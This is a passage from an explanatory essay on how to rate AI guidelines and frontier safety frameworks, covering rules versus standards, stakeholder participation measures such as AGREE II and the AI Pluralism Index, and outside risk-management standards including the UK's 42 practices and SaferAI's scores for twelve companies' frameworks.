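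Suppose that 200 women and 300 men apply in one quarter, and the software recommends 50 of the women (25%) and 90 of the men (30%). Two auditors could disagree about whether 25% and 30% are "similar". Using the wording of step 3, both would divide 25 by 30, get 83%, and conclude that the software had missed the threshold.

Writing step 2 required a value choice. Suppose that 100 of the women and 180 of the men were qualified for the job, and that the software recommended only qualified people. It would then have recommended half of the qualified applicants of each sex. Someone who thinks fairness means giving equally qualified people an equal chance would call this result fair, even though it fails the test in step 3.

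The final version also promises much less than the original, which covered every system and every kind of unfairness. The company could keep its new promise while its software unfairly rejected older applicants. It could even meet the threshold by recommending 83 men instead of 90, which would not help a single woman. A score of 4 means that the promise is clear, not that it is ambitious, so a rater needs to judge separately whether the promise is worth making. (What should happen after a breach is a matter of enforcement, and none of the versions settles it.)

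### The case for broad standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar problem as a choice between rules and standards. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives "do not go over 60 miles per hour" as an example of a rule and "do not drive unreasonably fast" as an example of a standard. They differ mainly in when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule make nearly all of that decision before any case arises, while those who write a standard leave much of it to the judge or official who handles the case. Most AI principles are standards in this sense.

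Defenders of broad standards point out that such standards let people with different values agree. Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when the people who reach it leave some of the reasoning unsettled. They may, for example, all support racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. American legislators were often able to create large regulatory agencies only because they agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to work out the details. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein calls agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech crucial to making constitutions. A summit of governments or a committee of 52 experts faces a similar task, and might never finish if it had to choose a measure of fairness first. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Maas and Stix apply the idea to AI policy, proposing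 that people worried about AI's near-term effects and those worried about its long-term effects could cooperate without first resolving their differences.

But Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on particulars, which supports the case for specific guidelines. People can accept a 60 mph speed limit without sharing a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when participants in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two directors of the hiring company might never agree on what fairness is, yet both accept a rule that the software must not use applicants' photographs. Broad wording therefore helps only when people agree on the aim and disagree about the details.

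Another argument for standards is that they still apply when technology changes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches for regulating frontier AI. One of its example rules requires developers to fine-tune models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. If developers found a safer method, the rule would still require the old one, whereas a requirement that systems be "safe and secure" would still apply. Laws that single out models by the amount of computation used in training have a related weakness, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself only a rough guide to its risk.

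Specific rules can also encourage box-ticking, where an organisation follows the text of a rule but ignores its purpose. The company that recommends seven fewer men is an example. An official applying a standard of fairness could reject that solution, but one applying the 90% rule could not. Blanchard and colleagues similarly warn that numerical measures in audits can lead people to focus on the numbers and overlook real harms.

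Sunstein adds that lawmakers often lack the information to write good rules, and that people should have a chance to argue that their case is different. This flexibility makes decisions less predictable and gives officials more room to abuse their discretion. Schuett and colleagues likewise accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

### When each side is right

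Sunstein concludes that nobody can choose between rules and standards in the abstract. The choice depends partly on how often the same decision comes up. Suppose a rule takes 200 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and five hours to apply. The rule takes 180 more hours to write but saves four hours per case, so it takes less total time after 45 cases. A policy on whether staff may paste personal data into a public chatbot will quickly pass 45 cases. A decision on whether to release a model with a new and dangerous capability may come up only a few times a year, so there is less to gain from settling it in advance.

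How specific a guideline should be also depends on how well people understand the hazard. American biosafety guidance sets precise requirements for laboratories, including where to place handwashing sinks, and Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on it. Schuett and colleagues think that the risks of frontier AI are less well understood and that many safety practices are still new. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles and move towards rules as knowledge improves, though they think some requirements could be rules from the start. This is a reasonable default, but they note that American nuclear regulation has moved the other way, becoming more principle-based over time.

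Their advice also depends on close supervision. They assume developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch how developers interpret the principles. Often no outside body supervises a company's voluntary guideline in this way. If the guideline is broad, the company decides both what the wording means and whether its own conduct complies.

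The other arguments for broad wording are also weaker for a single company than for a group of governments. A company's managers can settle disagreements among themselves and revise the document when the technology changes. Box-ticking remains a danger, but a company can reduce it by stating the broad aim next to the specific rule and promising to meet both. Raters therefore have good reason to expect a company's safety framework to be much more specific than a set of international principles.

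A broad clause in a company's document may be less vague than it looks. Sunstein points out that whether a legal provision works as a rule depends on how people interpret it, not just on its wording. The word "reasonable" can acquire a fairly definite meaning after enough decisions. A rater could give partial credit to a broad clause if the company names someone to interpret it and publishes the decisions, so that staff and outsiders can learn what it requires.

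## The view that affected people must have a say

If the managers of a company that sells hiring software decide by themselves what counts as fair, job applicants have to live with a choice they had no part in. Some critics therefore judge a guideline partly by who wrote it. They expect an organisation to involve its stakeholders, especially the people who use its AI systems or are affected by them.

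### Authority and knowledge

One argument for giving affected people a say is about authority. Guidelines contain value judgements on which reasonable people disagree, such as how much privacy to give up for a more accurate medical system. Bernd Stahl argues in *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* that technical and ethical experts cannot settle such questions alone, because many of these questions reflect existing disagreements in society about matters like just distribution. An engineer knows better than a job applicant how a company's hiring software works, but has no special standing to decide what the company owes applicants. On this argument, involving affected people matters even if the text stays the same, much as a law passed by a parliament has more authority than an identical decree.

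The rest of the case for involving affected people is that they notice harms a system's developers miss. An applicant with a stammer, for instance, may see at once what could go wrong with an automated interview. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* adds that broad principles written without local stakeholders can shift burdens onto users. It discusses the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", under which organisations should tell people in plain language when an automated system is in use. People who receive such a notice still have to understand it and work out what to do. Evidence can test whether involving affected people improves guidelines, and if it doesn't, this part of the case fails.

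According to BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement*, the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's due diligence guidelines both require companies to engage with the people they affect, though neither document is law.

### Who took part in writing guidelines

Few early guidelines met this standard. In a sample of 47 major AI ethics documents, 18 (38%) reported any stakeholder engagement and only four (9%) involved citizens. Only seven (15%) explained the method behind their ethical conclusions. Private companies were the least likely to engage stakeholders. The documents that reported engagement gave more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply.

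*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 112 documents from 2016 to mid-2019. It classed a document as "closed" if one organisation or a small committee wrote it, "semi-open" if several organisations or a moderate number of people did, and "participatory" if it drew on many people or organisations, for example through workshops or a public comment period. It also scored each document on 25 ethical topics, with 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion.

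| Sector | Documents | Closed process | Mean topics (of 25) | Mean score per topic (0 to 2) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 54 | About a quarter | 16.6 | 1.02 | 39 pages |
| NGOs, including universities and professional bodies | 32 | Similar to governments | 15.5 | 1.02 | 46 pages |
| Companies | 26 | About three quarters | 12 | 0.76 | 14 pages |

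These shares imply that roughly 70 of the 112 documents, or more than 60%, had a semi-open or participatory process. That is far above the 38% in the smaller sample, probably in large part because the definitions differ. A document written by the internal committees of an alliance of organisations could count as semi-open for Schiff and colleagues, but it had no stakeholder engagement by the stricter definition.

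Schiff and colleagues found that documents with little participation tended to cover fewer topics in less depth, but they consider this result inconclusive. Document length could also explain it, because the researchers judged participation only from each document's text, and a two-page list of principles has little room to describe workshops or discuss sixteen topics. The difference in depth also nearly disappears when absent topics are left out of the average, with all three sectors scoring between about 1.5 and 1.63. Companies covered fewer topics, but they discussed those topics in about as much depth as the other sectors did.

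It is therefore fairly clear that companies seldom reported involving outsiders, but much less clear that involving them improved the guidelines. Comparing drafts from before and after a consultation would test this better, because the organisation and subject would stay the same. Both samples predate safety frameworks, so they provide no evidence of how frontier developers write those.

### What guidance recommends and what companies do

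Affected people can help write a guideline or help design the AI systems it governs. An organisation can promise to involve them in design without having involved them in writing the guideline. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, examined whether companies involve people in design as published guidance recommends.

They began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, UN bodies and AlgorithmWatch, and left out companies' own guidelines. The organisations expected five benefits from involving stakeholders:

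- a fairer balance of power over decisions (26 organisations);
- a better understanding of the setting in which people will use the system (26);
- better anticipation of risks (22);
- more public understanding and trust (16);
- public scrutiny and monitoring (15).

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. The commonest reasons for involving stakeholders were commercial. For example, 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use, while only 11% wanted to give agency to the people it would affect. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases. Other groups did much worse:

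| Group | Practitioners who said the system affected this group | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Whether practitioners expected a system to affect a group made no statistically significant difference to whether they involved that group. They also tended to involve people late, by testing prototypes (42%) and usability (41%) after the company had already fixed the system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's aims together with users or other affected people. Eight thought their company's commercial interests might conflict with what stakeholders told it. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about bad publicity.

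The percentages are rough, since 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interviewees had volunteered for further studies and were probably keener on involvement than most of their colleagues, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described.

A promise to "engage stakeholders" gives a rater very little information by itself, because a company can keep it by asking a few customers to try a finished product. The promise is informative only if it specifies who will take part, at what stage, and which decisions they can change.

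### Scoring involvement with AGREE II

Medical guidelines set out how doctors should diagnose and treat a condition, and researchers have a standard instrument for rating them. The AGREE Collaboration developed the original version in 2003, according to *Quality Assessment of Clinical Practice Guidelines Developed by Professional Societies in Turkey*. The current version, AGREE II, has 23 items in six domains, plus two overall judgements. Each appraiser rates every item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

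Salmon, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Quality appraisal of clinical practice guidelines*, list all 23 items. Three of them make up the domain of stakeholder involvement. An appraiser has to judge whether the group that developed the guideline included all the relevant professions, whether it sought the views of the target population (such as patients), and whether it clearly defined the guideline's intended users. The score for a domain is

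(obtained − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100%.

Suppose two appraisers rate the hiring company's guideline as follows, with applicants as the target population.

| Item | Appraiser 1 | Appraiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant professions took part | 5 | 4 |
| The company sought applicants' views | 1 | 2 |
| The intended users are clear | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The obtained score is 20. With two appraisers and three items, the minimum is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and the maximum is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, so the domain score is (20 − 6) / (42 − 6) = 14/36, or 39%. Dividing 20 by 42 would give 48%, which is too high because even the worst possible guideline gets 6 points.

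Only one of the three items concerns affected people, so the domain is a weak test of whether they had a say. If both appraisers gave 7 for the professions, 7 for the intended users and 1 for applicants' views, the total would be 30 and the score 67%. Salmon and colleagues call a guideline "high" quality if it exceeds 60% in at least five domains. A guideline could therefore pass on stakeholder involvement even if its developers never spoke to an affected person. A rater who cares about participation should report the item on affected people's views separately.

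Medical guidelines themselves often score badly on stakeholder involvement. In a study by Salmon and colleagues, four appraisers rated twelve guidelines on a disorder of the parathyroid glands and agreed closely. The mean score for stakeholder involvement was 47.9%, ranging from 8.3% to 79.2%. Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of best evidence for drainage tube management*, gave four guidelines on surgical infections higher scores of 65% to 78%, but stakeholder involvement was still one of the two weakest domains.

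### Does AGREE II suit AI guidelines?

*Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used AGREE II to rate 36 documents on AI in medicine and found a mean score of 51.6% for stakeholder involvement. Only seven had taken account of patients' values and preferences. The five on AI ethics and governance averaged 52.5%, although only one of them, from the World Health Organization, had drawn on patients' views. The averages, though not the count of seven, need some caution because the paper reports a few domain scores above 100%, which the formula cannot produce.

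Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues, in *Guidelines and standard frameworks for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2025), applied the instrument to eleven guidelines on reporting medical AI research. They consider all six domains suitable for any kind of guideline, apart from two items specific to medical practice, item 11 (health benefits and side effects) and item 16 (options for managing a condition).

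That seems too optimistic for the documents that companies and governments publish about AI in general. The following table is a suggested adaptation.

| Domain | Items | Fit with an organisation's AI guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Good, if the rater replaces the health question with the systems and decisions covered |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Good, with affected people as the target population |
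| Rigour of development | 8 | Partial: external review and a procedure for updates carry over, but a search for evidence cannot settle a choice of values |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Good, apart from item 16 |
| Applicability | 4 | Good, since it covers practical tools, resources, obstacles and monitoring |
| Editorial independence | 2 | Poor for a company, better for a professional body or an expert committee |

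Editorial independence is the hardest domain to apply to AI guidelines. One of its items requires that the funder's views have not influenced the content. In medicine, this guards against cases such as a drug manufacturer paying for a guideline that recommends its drug. A company's AI guideline is supposed to express the company's views, so it would fail this item however good it was. A rater could instead ask whether anyone without a financial interest in the company had reviewed the text.

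Missing information is another obstacle. *Ethical Conduct of Research with Migrants and Refugees*, a review of research ethics guidelines, tried to use AGREE II but found too little information to score most domains. One-page lists of AI principles would present the same problem. A low score for such a list might mean that the organisation consulted nobody, or only that it didn't report what it did.

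Shiferaw and colleagues also advise against combining the six domain scores into one. An average would let a clear layout make up for a lack of consultation, which people who value participation want to prevent.

### The AI Pluralism Index

Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, offers a method designed for AI from the start. The AI Pluralism Index, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, measures how far affected people can shape an AI producer's aims, data, safeguards and products. It rates the producer, such as a company or research consortium, and relies on public evidence. Four "pillars" each carry a quarter of the weight:

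- participatory governance, such as consultations and advisory bodies;
- inclusivity and diversity, including languages, accessibility and the make-up of teams;
- transparency, such as model cards and histories of changes;
- accountability, including audits, incident reports and ways to appeal.

The evidence must have a date and a stable web address, and anyone must be able to read it without paying or logging in. Private assurances get no credit, and neither does a statement of principles without a mechanism or an advisory board that has not published its charter, members, meeting schedule and output. For credit under participatory governance, the evidence must show at least one complete cycle in which people gave input, the producer considered it, reached a decision, and then either acted on it or explained why not. A full point also requires participants from several regions of the world,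 while a mechanism limited to one country gets half a point.

These rules are much stricter than AGREE II's single item on the target population. If the hiring company surveyed 5,000 applicants and never published what it did with their answers, it would get no credit for the survey.

Raters often cannot find out whether a producer does something, and Mushkani handles these unknowns in three ways. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators, and a rater scores four of them at 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 but finds no information on the other six. The coverage, or share of indicators with a score, is 40%.

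| Treatment of the six unknowns | Calculation | Pillar score |
|---|---|---|
| Count each as 0 ("evidence") | 2 / 10 | 0.2 |
| Leave them out ("known-only") | 2 / 4 | 0.5 |
| Count each as 1 ("optimistic") | (2 + 6) / 10 | 0.8 |

Mushkani recommends that organisations buying AI systems use the lowest score, and that researchers use the known-only score along with the full range. The scoring rules give 0 for an indicator with "no verifiable artifact", which is hard to tell apart from an unknown. If the rater in the example recorded all six unknowns as 0, the known-only score would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 without any new information about the producer.

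The pilot used evidence from May to September 2025. Under the known-only treatment, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 with about 40% coverage, and Anthropic scored 0.20 with about 28%. Stability AI, Mistral AI and Google DeepMind scored between 0.15 and 0.17. Six producers, including Meta, Alibaba Cloud and the research collaboration BigScience, scored near 0.14, and VinAI scored 0.12. Median coverage was about 18%.

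Coverage is too low for the ranking to mean much. If each producer's coverage were the same in all four pillars, OpenAI's range would run from 0.13 (0.32 × 0.40) to 0.73 (0.13 + 0.60) and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. The pilot does support the more modest conclusion that none of these producers had published much evidence of letting outsiders influence its decisions.

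Half of the index also measures transparency and accountability, so a producer can raise its score without involving anyone. Mushkani acknowledges that the method favours well-resourced providers and under-represents community projects, many of which were one-off experiments. BigScience may be an example, since it built its language model as an open scientific project but scored less than half as much as OpenAI.

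### When consultation is token

Consultation is token when an organisation collects opinions and then does what it had already planned. Schiff and colleagues warn that such "participation-washing" can undermine the benefits of taking part. It also happens outside companies. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software projects that involved outside stakeholders. Most of the projects gave these stakeholders no power over the core objectives.

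This is a good reason to distrust a simple count of consultations, but a rater can look for signs of influence instead. Mushkani suggests that organisations publish a table listing each proposal they received, whether they accepted it, and why. Such a table helps participants too. *Mapping the flow of knowledge as guidance for ethics implementation*, a study of a consultation on a medical AI application, found that a clear purpose and openness about what participants' contributions had changed were important in keeping them engaged. Their understanding of the technology also affected how willing and able they were to take part, so an organisation may have to explain its system before it asks for opinions.

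A published table is still open to manipulation. The hiring company could accept 90 suggestions about wording and reject the 10 that asked for a stricter fairness threshold, then advertise an acceptance rate of 90%. A rater therefore can't rely on the rate alone and has to read the rejected suggestions and judge whether the company's reasons for rejecting them are convincing.

### Whether broad input dilutes a text

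Consulting more people may make a guideline less specific, because vague wording is easier to agree on. A participant with a strong interest can also get a clause removed. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives did this in the European Commission's expert group.

Some evidence counts against this objection. Of the eleven medical AI guidelines that Shiferaw and colleagues rated, TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI scored highest on both stakeholder involvement and rigour of development. In the sample of 47 ethics documents, those with engagement were easier to apply. But well-funded projects can afford both wide consultation and careful methods, and guidelines for reporting research are written for specialists who already share many aims. The wider range of topics in participatory documents doesn't answer the objection, because adding every participant's favourite topic is one way to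 dilute a text.

The risk probably depends more on who can block a clause than on how many people contribute. If every participant has a veto, the text can include only what all of them will tolerate. A small drafting team that must answer comments in public can hear from thousands of people and still write a precise rule. The expert group's trouble seems to have come from interested parties inside the drafting process, and a rater should check for these as carefully as for public consultation.

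Specialists should design the tests in safety frameworks, such as a test for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The public cannot be expected to do this, and a vote on the method would probably make it worse. But specialists have no greater right than the potential victims to decide how much risk of such an attack is acceptable.

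## The view that guidelines should meet an outside standard of risk management

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how thoroughly to test their models and how much risk to accept. Airlines and nuclear power station operators cannot do this, because regulators and long-established standards set out what their safety plans must cover, and inspectors check the plans against those requirements. Some researchers want raters to judge AI safety frameworks the same way, against a standard from outside the industry rather than against competitors' frameworks.

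### Why not compare companies with one another?

Comparing companies' frameworks shows which is best, but not whether any is good enough. Suppose three companies' frameworks contain 10, 15 and 20 of the 100 safeguards a nuclear inspector would expect. The third company ranks first but still lacks 80 of them, and it has little reason to add more until a competitor catches up.

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' frameworks include rules for comparing the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models. Meta's framework reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model no more dangerous than one already on the market might not qualify. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection. The company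 reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It also promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

Such a clause can make sense for one company, which may achieve little by holding back alone. But if every company has one, a single developer that cuts its safeguards gives all the others grounds to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a serious problem for companies and governments, but it does not reduce the resulting risk. A rater with a fixed standard would at least record the fall in protection, which a rater who compared companies with each other might miss.

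### The UK government's 42 practices

Researchers assessed companies' safety policies against an outside standard in 2023, before most developers had a safety framework. On 27 October, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of 42 practices in nine categories. The six companies that wrote safety policies for the summit released them on the same day, at the government's request. Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then scored each policy against the list.

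A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it didn't meet, so the maximum was 84. At least two people scored or checked every item. The group converted the totals into grades, from A for 90% or more down to F for less than 50%.

| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
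| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy yet on adding safeguards as models become more capable |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | The same, since it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | The same, since it had not yet published that policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security for model weights, and preventing misuse |

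Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices. The true share may be lower, because a "maybe" earned half marks. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to 69 points, which it could have reached by meeting 34 practices, scoring "maybe" on one and failing seven. It could also have met only 27 and scored "maybe" on the other 15, in which case it clearly met 64% of the list.

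The results also depended on how the government worded its practices. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the researchers thought might be too broad or vague. None met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. An outside standard therefore needs to be as specific as the documents it is used to judge.

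A standard can also contain a disputed policy choice. Meta favoured releasing model weights for anyone to download, and a company that does so gives up many ways of preventing misuse. The government acknowledged this in its list, along with the benefit that outsiders can examine open models more closely. Meta's 48% therefore partly reflects a disagreement about open release. Readers who think open release of powerful models is dangerous will consider the low mark correct, but others need to know how much of the score depends on that opinion.

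### The rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung

A government's list is used to check whether a company has adopted certain practices. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed assessing whether a framework would keep risks acceptable. Their rubric has seven criteria.

| Group | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
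| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have the power to do so? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

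The rubric adds 21 indicators to make these questions more concrete. One indicator of credibility is whether there are clear causal pathways by which the framework would keep risks down. Suppose a company promises to test whether its model helps beginners make a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if it does. A grader would want reasons to believe that the test detects such help and that the company can stop thieves from taking the unreleased model.

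A framework receives a grade on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), based on what the stakes require. A C, for instance, means that the level of effort it shows falls just short of that requirement. The top grade can require more than current best practice. Alaga and colleagues suggest that an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify its safety. By that standard, a company could follow every current recommendation and still deserve a poor grade.

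They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. External researchers could fill in a survey, which keeps the graders independent. In a Delphi study, graders would discuss their reasons at a workshop and could then change their grades. Alternatively, an auditor could interview key staff and read confidential documents. An audit seems best for grading compliance and empowerment, because a public framework may contain little about budgets, incentives or who can overrule whom.

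The paper did not grade any real frameworks, and its table of sample grades is only an illustration. It acknowledges that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. All seven criteria count equally, although they are unlikely to be equally important. The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a D for robustness might not know what to change.

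### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks avoids this last problem by scoring specific practices. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and others, which combines risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with practices emerging in AI. They sorted the 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

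- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that it was reaching the limit.
- Risk treatment covers security for model weights, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control (an AI system acting in ways its developer cannot stop), and checks that these measures keep working.
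- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and how auditors, the board and the public find out about them.

This standard centres on "if-then" rules that pair a threshold for danger with a threshold for protection. For example, a company might promise that if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, fewer than 1% of attempts to get round its safeguards will succeed. If the company cannot meet the protection threshold, it should stop development or deployment until it can.

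The researchers scored every framework on every criterion, giving 780 scores. They used the following scale, which has smaller steps near the ends to distinguish a missing commitment from one that a company barely mentions.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information and sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
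| 75% | Substantial detail and minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Each score comes with quotations, reasons and a suggestion for improvement, and other members of the team reviewed the initial scores. A company can see which sentence lowered its score, and a critic can argue about that sentence instead of the whole ranking. SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies known for promoting safety were far from having strong practices. The scores below come from the longer study published in 2026.

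### Scoring a passage on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk an organisation is willing to accept. Ideally, it combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The study's glossary gives the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

The easiest criterion on this subject is whether a company has defined its tolerance for every risk, at least in words. Three real passages received very different marks.

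| Company | What its framework contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | 75% |
| xAI | A limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but no tolerance for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm" with no definition of the terms, and no tolerance for misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) | 10% |

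xAI gave figures and Meta did not, yet Meta scored higher because the criterion asks for a tolerance that covers every risk. Two further criteria ask for numbers. One requires a company to attach probabilities to its scenarios, and the other requires a figure for both probability and severity. Meta received 10% on the first of these, for expressing a hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks, and 0% on the second.

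These three criteria have equal weight, so Meta's average for defining its tolerance was (75 + 10 + 0) / 3, or 28%. That average makes up 80% of the mark for risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how a company set its tolerance, for instance by consulting the public, and Meta scored zero on that part. Its final mark was 0.8 × 28%, or about 22%, the highest of the twelve.

A company with a perfect verbal definition, no probabilities and no process would receive only 27%. A low mark for risk tolerance can therefore reflect SaferAI's demand for probabilities, even when the writing is clear. SaferAI has good reason to ask for them, because a reader who sees only a limit of 100 deaths cannot know whether the company would accept a one in ten chance of those deaths or only a one in ten million chance.

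Similar passages did not always get the same mark. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and received 10% on the criterion about probabilities. xAI gave comparable figures and received 0%. But receiving 10% would have added only about a quarter of a point to xAI's overall score, because risk tolerance counts for 35% of its dimension and each dimension for 25% of the total.

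### What the twelve frameworks scored

Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The last row of the table combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
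| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
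| Composite of the best | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

These figures don't show that company policies deteriorated after 2023, when Anthropic scored 82%. The two teams read different documents, and SaferAI's standard is much harder to meet than the British list. (SaferAI's order of companies also differs from that of some other rankings, partly because it scores only the frameworks.)

The frameworks were especially weak on several matters:

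- Nine of the twelve scored 0% for a process to discover unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Developers mostly described research they hoped to do.
- No company set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse could fail.
- The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Seven companies also scored 0% for internal audits of AI risk.
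- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The composite suggests that much better frameworks are possible. For example, it combines Anthropic's 100% for setting how often it will test its models with OpenAI's 90% for explaining how it will draw out their full abilities during testing. OpenAI scored 0% on the frequency of testing, so it could improve considerably by adopting one commitment from a competitor. The composite gets little more than half marks against SaferAI's standard, though a rater who only compared companies with each other would give it full marks.

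But the composite is not a real document, and no company has shown that it could carry out all of these practices together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. They note that the leading developers might have something to learn from these companies. They also suggest another explanation, that companies find it easier to publish ambitious promises when they face less pressure to carry them out.

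### Lower marks for "may" and "as appropriate"

SaferAI scores firm commitments higher than discretionary language such as "we may consider". A framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do about a danger, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan before they need it. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to pause training when a model passes a certain threshold, but a company that promised only to consider a pause can carry on training without breaking its word.

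Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary language in their commitments on pausing, where a firm promise matters most. Executives usually keep the final decision too. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Companies also postpone decisions by promising to develop a safeguard later. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models with the most worrying reasoning abilities, but did not specify the approaches or say when they would be ready.

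The study has no fixed deduction for hedged commitments, so the effect of hedging on a score is hard to isolate. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and it scored 50% on the criterion about halting development. OpenAI committed to halting development at its critical thresholds but also scored 50%, because it did not address withdrawing a model that it had already released. The scores alone do not distinguish xAI's hedged promise from OpenAI's incomplete one, so readers have to consult the written reasons.

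There is also a case for flexible wording, because precise rules can go out of date and nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models. The study cites Holden Karnofsky's argument, in his account of the third version of Anthropic's policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. Outside audits can also hold a company to account, since an auditor can check what the company does even if its public promises are loose. SaferAI gives credit for such audits on some criteria.

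Whether hedging is a fault depends on what a framework is for. Discretion is useful in a document that helps staff develop and improve their methods, but it is a serious weakness in one that outsiders use to hold the company to its word. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks suit the first purpose better. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now rely on frameworks for accountability, so a rater has good reason to take marks off for a hedge. The rater could fairly restore some of those marks if the company states what evidence would justify an exception and who has to approve it.

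### What the scores leave out

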